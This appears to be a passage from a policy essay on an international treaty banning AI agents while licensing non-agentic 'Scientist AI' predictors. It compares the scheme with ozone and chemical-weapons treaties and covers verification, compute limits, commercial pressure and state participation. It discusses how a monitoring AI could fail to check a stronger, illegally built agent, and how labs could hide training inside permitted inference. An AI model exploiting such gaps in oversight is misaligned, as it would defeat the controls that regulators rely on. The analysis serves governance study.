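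Chip inspectors would also struggle to tell permitted work from forbidden work. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task, and a separate process then adjusts the model according to the results. For Olmo 3's larger reasoning model, generating the attempts took 87% of the energy used in the final stages of training. Morrison and colleagues describe this generation step as functionally identical to running a finished model for users. A site licensed to answer scientists' questions could therefore train an agent part of the time with little visible change in its electricity use. Inspectors would need to see what software the chips were running, because training releases nothing like the CFC-11 that drifted from China to monitoring stations abroad.

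### Speed

AI may change faster than treaty bodies can decide. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took 19 years to settle the rule on spraying sedatives. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments had to apply for essential-use exemptions at least nine months before the annual meeting.

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, a licence for a fixed amount of computation would, by the end of the nine months, allow a model that had needed more than twice as much computation at the start. If the parties left a limit unchanged for five years, it would become about 240 times looser.

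The best reply is to set a default for when the parties fail to decide. If a project may not start without approval, a slow decision delays the project without weakening the restriction. The limit on computation could also fall by two thirds each year unless the parties voted to keep it, which would roughly cancel the gain in efficiency if the estimate is right. Slow decisions would still have drawbacks, since a year's delay to a system that finds medicines could lead to avoidable deaths, and frustrated governments might stop asking for permission.

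A limit on computation also creates a particular difficulty for Scientist AI, because its designers expect it to become more accurate, and so safer, with more computing power. They also wrote in 2025 that a system used to check AI agents must be at least as capable as the agents. Wiblin reports the criticism that matching frontier models costs so much that Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter. A treaty that held agents back would make matching them easier, because Scientist AI would need to be only as capable as the agents that already exist. It might still fail to check a stronger agent that someone had built illegally.

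### The commercial value of agents

The permissions that stayed narrow were mostly for things that few people wanted, or that chemists were learning to replace. AI agents are very different. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars today, or roughly eighty times the world's yearly output. The estimate is speculative, but even a small fraction of it would exceed the value of anything the Montreal Protocol restricted.

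Supporters of an exception can reply that a predictor would provide some of the benefits people want from agents, such as forecasting, suggesting hypotheses and picking out promising drugs. HFC inhalers showed that governments will restrict a valuable product more readily when a substitute exists. But a predictor is a poor substitute for a system that writes software or runs an office. Wiblin says the world's demand for agents was, until recently, the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI, and Bengio has responded by extending the design so that it can act.

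Licensed laboratories would probably come under the same pressure. They would hold the best legal models, and each would have a plausible reason to ask for a little more scaffolding. The licence should therefore require a scientific need and exclude lost income as a reason. The critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide accepted market disruption as a reason, and they started out very large.

This is the most serious objection, and it applies to the ban as much as to the exception. If governments won't give up agents, careful wording for predictors will make little difference. Even if they do agree, the demand for agents will remain, and people will try to use any loose exception to meet it.

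### Whether strict terms would drive states away

Strict licensing could keep out a country whose membership matters. Suppose ten states can train very large models. With a loose exception all ten join, and each has a 10% chance of using the exception to build a dangerous agent, so one does so on average. Strict licensing cuts the chance to 2%, but one state stays out and builds an agent openly. The expected number is then

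9 × 0.02 + 1 = 1.18

On these invented figures, losing one capable state cancels the whole benefit of the stricter terms. If all ten had joined, the number would have been 0.2. The result would also change if the absent state would have cheated or left anyway. The Soviet Union's membership of the Biological Weapons Convention suggests this is possible.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that states can accept strict limits, but few of its members had much use for sarin. States without the chips to train a large model might accept strict terms in exchange for access to a shared predictor. The United States and China could build their own, so access would be worth much less to them. They would be more likely to accept limits if each could verify the other's compliance, and they might refuse a system in which smaller countries could vote down their projects.

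Negotiators could offer a generous allowance at first and reduce it later, an approach that kept the United States inside the methyl bromide system. This is riskier with AI, because a generous limit in the first year could do lasting harm even if the parties tightened it in the second. Farmers used up methyl bromide when they injected it into the soil, so they had none left when an exemption ended. But a laboratory would still have its trained predictor after its licence expired. The parties could order it to delete the model, but inspectors could not be sure that it had kept no copy.
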